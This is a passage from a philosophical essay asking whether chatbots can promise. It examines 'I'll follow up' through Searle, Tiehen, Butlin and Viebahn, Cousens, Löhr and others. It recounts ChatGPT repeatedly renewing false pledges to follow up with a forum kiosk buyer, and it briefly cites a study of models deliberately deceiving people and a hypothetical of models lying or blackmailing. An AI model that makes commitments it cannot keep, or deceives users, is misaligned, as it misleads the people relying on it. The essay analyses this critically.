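Suppose one of the slips contains a request for a phone call, and the man copies out the symbols for "I'll call you tomorrow". He has promised nothing, for the same reason as Ann, though unlike her he will never find out what he wrote. If a language model is like the room, "I'll follow up" is not a promise in any deployment, and adding a scheduler wouldn't make it one. Searle considered a version in which some of the symbols come from a camera and others move a robot's limbs, and replied that the man would still only be matching shapes.

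According to the most common objection, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the slips, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. On this view, the "I" in "I'll call you tomorrow" isn't the man. He is more like the computer's processor, and we wouldn't ask whether a processor meant to call. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the objection has to say that two speakers would then share one head, which sounds strange but is hard to refute.

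The argument may also wrongly imply that people don't understand English, because no single nerve cell does. Searle replied that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program only simulates them, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He did not identify those powers, so his reply doesn't help anyone check whether a particular machine has them.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, extends Searle's argument to commitments. Keshet distinguishes states that mean something to whoever has them from states of a device that have only the meaning people give them. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is faulty but not mistaken. A person who intends to keep a promise can later see that she has failed, and can own or disown the commitment. Keshet argues that a language model has no point of view from which to do this, because it only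 computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the program then draws one.

Keshet is right that such a draw is not a choice. If a chatbot answers the same request with "I'll follow up" four times in ten and "I can't follow up" the other six, drawing the first reply doesn't commit it to anything. The rest of the argument is weaker. Keshet describes models that learn only by predicting text and never sample their own output in training. That is true of the first stage, but companies usually then have the model write replies and adjust its weights according to how people or automatic checks score them. Models therefore learn from the results of what they write as well as from human examples, though this doesn't show that they have intentions.

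*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) also cites some evidence from inside the models. Todd and colleagues found internal states that seem to stand for whole tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish or naming a country's capital, and could make a model start or stop a task by altering them. Guiding action in this way is part of what intentions do. But condition 7 requires the speaker to intend its words to put it under an obligation, and a state that stands for translating into Spanish is very different from such an intention.

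### Conscious of what one is doing

Condition 1 requires speaker and hearer to be conscious of what they are doing. This could mean that the speaker must have experiences. There is no agreed way to tell whether a language model does, so on this reading it is unclear whether one meets the condition. It could also mean only that the speaker must know what act he is performing. Ann fails the condition on this second reading, because although she is awake when she recites her Dutch sentence, she doesn't know that she is talking about a bicycle, let alone promising to return it.

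On the second reading, a model could partly meet the condition, with help from its developers. A chatbot that has no information about when it runs doesn't know what it is committing itself to when it writes "I'll follow up", but its developers can put that information in its instructions. It would also have to know that it was promising. ChatGPT at least used the right vocabulary when it told the kiosk buyer that it owed them results, but anyone persuaded by the Chinese room argument will answer that the man with the rule book could have copied out the same words without understanding them.

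### A speaker who knows nothing of minds

Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that models can't have intentions about anyone's mental states, and that speech acts require such intentions. He takes no stand on whether models have other intentions.

Tiehen's argument begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. When the church had held prayers for rain within the past month, the chance of a wet day was 71% higher. The records fit the theory that prayer brings rain, but they fit equally well the explanation the researchers prefer, that a long drought makes people pray and also tends to end in rain. Choosing between the two requires assumptions about causes that the records don't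 supply. Standard language models start without any such assumptions, so on Pearl's view they never learn about causes.

Psychologists call the ability to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires "theory of mind". Tiehen takes this to be knowledge of causes, for instance that beliefs and desires together cause actions. If models can't grasp causes, they have no concept of a belief or an intention. But on the view that Tiehen adopts, a speaker who asserts or promises something must intend the hearer to recognise that very intention. He imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. When the chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain", it isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond.

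Tiehen's argument bears most directly on condition 8 of Searle's conditions for promising. Conditions 6 and 7 require the speaker to intend an act and an obligation, neither of which is a mental state. Only condition 8 requires him to intend the hearer to believe something by recognising his intention. Someone who dropped this condition, about which Searle himself had doubts, could accept what Tiehen says about theory of mind and still allow that a model might promise. However, a speaker with no grasp of causes could hardly intend to send a reminder, so condition 6 would also be hard to meet. Tiehen admits that his argument may not work on theories of speech acts that don't require the speaker to think about minds.

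The first step is open to question, because Pearl's point concerns data that record only which things occur together. Many chatbots have also learned from scores given to their own replies, and an agent that calls tools sees what happens as a result. Both are closer to running an experiment than to reading church records. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and assumes it to see what follows.

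Models also do fairly well on tests of theory of mind. One researcher estimated that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds in predicting what a person with a false belief will do. Tiehen replies that children have to infer mental states they can't see, whereas a model can learn which words go with "believes" and "wants". He suggests looking at conduct instead. A system that understood minds would use that understanding all the time, so if models regularly lied to people or blackmailed them to get what they wanted, that would be much stronger evidence against him than any test score. A 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues seems to show models deliberately deceiving people, but he leaves it as a matter for further research.

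ChatGPT's false pledges on the forum don't meet Tiehen's test, because it is hard to see what goal they served. Oddly, though, under this test the best evidence that a model can promise would be evidence that it is good at deceiving people.

### Nothing to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and if the people it deals with can sanction it. On Williams and Bayne's account of the second requirement, people must be able to track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it.

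Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may come close to this, since people learn how far to trust them and training on human ratings adjusts their behaviour. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. Nobody would say that those people had punished the thermometer. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

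They wrote about assertion, but the argument seems to suit promises at least as well, because a person who breaks a promise has let someone down and can expect to be reproached. The kiosk buyer reproached ChatGPT for most of a day, and it apologized but lost nothing by doing so. By contrast, if Ben tells Carl, the man with amnesia, that Carl never called him, Carl will be sorry, even though he doesn't remember promising.

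One could object that some people are beyond the reach of sanctions too. A dying man can promise to leave Ben his watch and then leave it to someone else, and no reproach can affect him once he is dead. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that, unlike a thermometer, he is still the kind of being for whom things can go badly. Sanctions can also reach the company behind a chatbot, because users who feel let down may cancel their subscriptions. So their argument shows at most that the model can't promise, and the company might still be able to.

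### Committed by what one says

On other accounts, whether a speaker is bound depends on what they have publicly said. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can hold them to. David Lewis compared a conversation to a game whose score changes with each thing people say. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens applies the idea of a score to promises in emails that a person or a language model may have written.

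If a promise requires an intention, the recipient of such an email can't be sure that it contains a promise, and people would have to stop relying on promises made online. Cousens proposes that an utterance gets its force from what it adds to the conversational score, rather than from the speaker's intention or the hearer's recognition of it. On this view, models can promise. It may also follow that people can promise without intending to, which Cousens thinks is worth accepting. Ann, for example, would have promised to return the bicycle.

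It is hard to say what the score is when the two sides disagree. After their talk, Mrs Bardell would have recorded an engagement and Pickwick a new manservant. The natural solution is to go by what a reasonable listener would have recorded, which brings back the hearer's standard.

With a chatbot there is usually less to dispute, because the score can be read from the transcript. Pickwick denied the engagement as soon as he learned of it, whereas ChatGPT could have denied its commitment each time the kiosk buyer complained, but for most of a day renewed it instead. On a view like Cousens's, ChatGPT had plainly promised.

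Löhr thinks we can't avoid descriptions like this, because our only words for what chatbots do are the ones we use for human speech. Those words imply that somebody owes something to somebody in particular. But a chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything, and Löhr argues that often nobody else can owe it instead. He concludes that either chatbots don't speak at all, and we have no language for what they do, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option.

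The idea that chatbots don't speak isn't so hard to accept. People say that a satnav "told" them to turn left without believing that it gave them an order. The philosopher Fintan Mallory holds that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which we treat it as a character who can speak. Williams and Bayne object that this puts a chatbot on a level with a pocket calculator. Their complaint is fair, but Mallory's account still shows that we can describe a machine that only seems to promise.

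It is less clear what a wider notion of responsibility would give the user. Within a conversation, she can hold a chatbot to its word in a limited way, because it can explain itself, take something back or do what it said it would. But if it says it will follow up tomorrow and has no scheduler, the chatbot that owes her the message won't be running the next day. Blaming the chatbot might also help the company avoid blame.

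Many philosophers would rather say the company speaks through its chatbot. Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines in its name. Löhr accepts this model for purchases, because a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa has a contract with Amazon. But he denies that it covers everything an assistant says. In one of his examples, Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out and then fails to. Amazon can check whether the program is working properly, but it cannot predict or control what a device still learning from its owner will say. This objection is much weaker for "I'll follow up" from a stateless chatbot. The company may not foresee the sentence, but it knows its product has no scheduler.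 It can prevent the failure by adding one, or do a good deal to discourage such pledges.

### Could there be half a promise?

Williams and Bayne think chatbots are best described as making proto-assertions, which fall between asserting and not asserting. They use the same term for a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. It is hard to say whether she has asserted anything, because she may only partly understand the word and probably can't think about what her listener believes. Chatbots have a partial grasp of many concepts, and their internal states function somewhat like beliefs. In one experiment, researchers shifted a model's internal activity and made it treat false statements as true. Chatbots also respond to correction to some extent. In Williams and Bayne's view, the arguments against chatbot assertion therefore show that chatbots have the required features only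 in part.

Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. They say that promising, like asserting and betting, is a "qualitative" notion, so that one either does it or doesn't. This is more convincing for a single promise than for the ability to promise, which children surely learn gradually. But after Ann has spoken, it would be odd to say that Ben has half a right to his book, because either she has made a promise he can release her from or she hasn't.

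A proto-promise would also be less useful than a proto-assertion. Parents can learn from "Zoo!" where their daughter has been, whether or not she has fully asserted it, and a chatbot's answer to a factual question can be useful in the same way. But a user who hears "I'll follow up" wants the follow-up, or at least the right to complain if it doesn't come, and the words alone don't provide either.

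Williams and Bayne begin by arguing that developers train chatbots to be informative, which gives their statements the function of being true. The counterpart for promises would be a system built to do what it says it will do. A chatbot has something like this function if it reliably calls its scheduler whenever it writes "I'll remind you", but not if it has no scheduler. So the middle position may carry over to promises, but only for some deployments, and a stateless chatbot might be a proto-asserter without being a proto-promisor.

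Parents often treat a small child's "I'll be good" as practice. They remind her of it later, but they don't plan their day around it. It would be sensible to treat a chatbot's pledges the same way, except that reminding a stateless chatbot teaches it nothing that lasts into the next conversation.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, try to evaluate what chatbots say without deciding whether they have minds. For commissives, the class of speech acts that includes promises, their test is whether the speaker honours the commitment. They see a problem for systems that lack memory or understand only part of what they said earlier. A chatbot may promise to help if your bicycle breaks down, but a promise made without understanding what this involves, or the capacity to do it, "seems destined to fail". They suggest that developers might restrict the kinds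 of statement a chatbot can make.

That is a reasonable way to judge how a promise turned out, but not whether one was made. If only honoured commitments were valid promises, nobody could break a valid promise. Their remark about capacity has held up better than their remark about memory, because Tang and colleagues found that a chatbot with memory but no scheduler still can't send a reminder on time.

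### "I'll follow up" by each standard

If models can't have the intentions that Searle requires, "I'll follow up" is not a promise when judged by what the speaker intended. None of the arguments that models can't have these intentions is conclusive. The Chinese room depends on an intuition about the man in the room that many people don't extend to the whole system, and Tiehen's argument relies on Pearl's disputed view of what models can learn. If a model can intend to be bound, the words may be a promise, depending on whether it had that intention in the particular case. Its conduct is evidence of this only where it could have acted differently.

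This standard gives companies a convenient excuse. Pickwick could clear himself by showing what he had been thinking about, but a company could claim that none of its chatbot's pledges are promises, because a language model has no intentions. Austin wanted to deny much the same excuse to the man who won't pay a lost bet.

If we judge a promise by what the hearer could reasonably understand, the same sentence can be a promise to one user and not to another. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to let her know tomorrow whether her refund has arrived, and the company advertises that the chatbot can send reminders. If it answers "I'll follow up", she can reasonably take this as a promise. An engineer who is testing the same chatbot and knows that the scheduler is switched off can't, and neither could a user who has just read a clear notice that the chatbot never sends messages first.

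Mrs Bardell could have cleared up her mistake by asking Pickwick what he meant. A user can also ask a chatbot whether it will really follow up, but the kiosk buyer kept asking and got one new deadline after another. A user's mistake is therefore easier to excuse than Mrs Bardell's. But the hearer's standard establishes only that the user was entitled to think she had received a promise, not whether she should complain to the chatbot or to the company.
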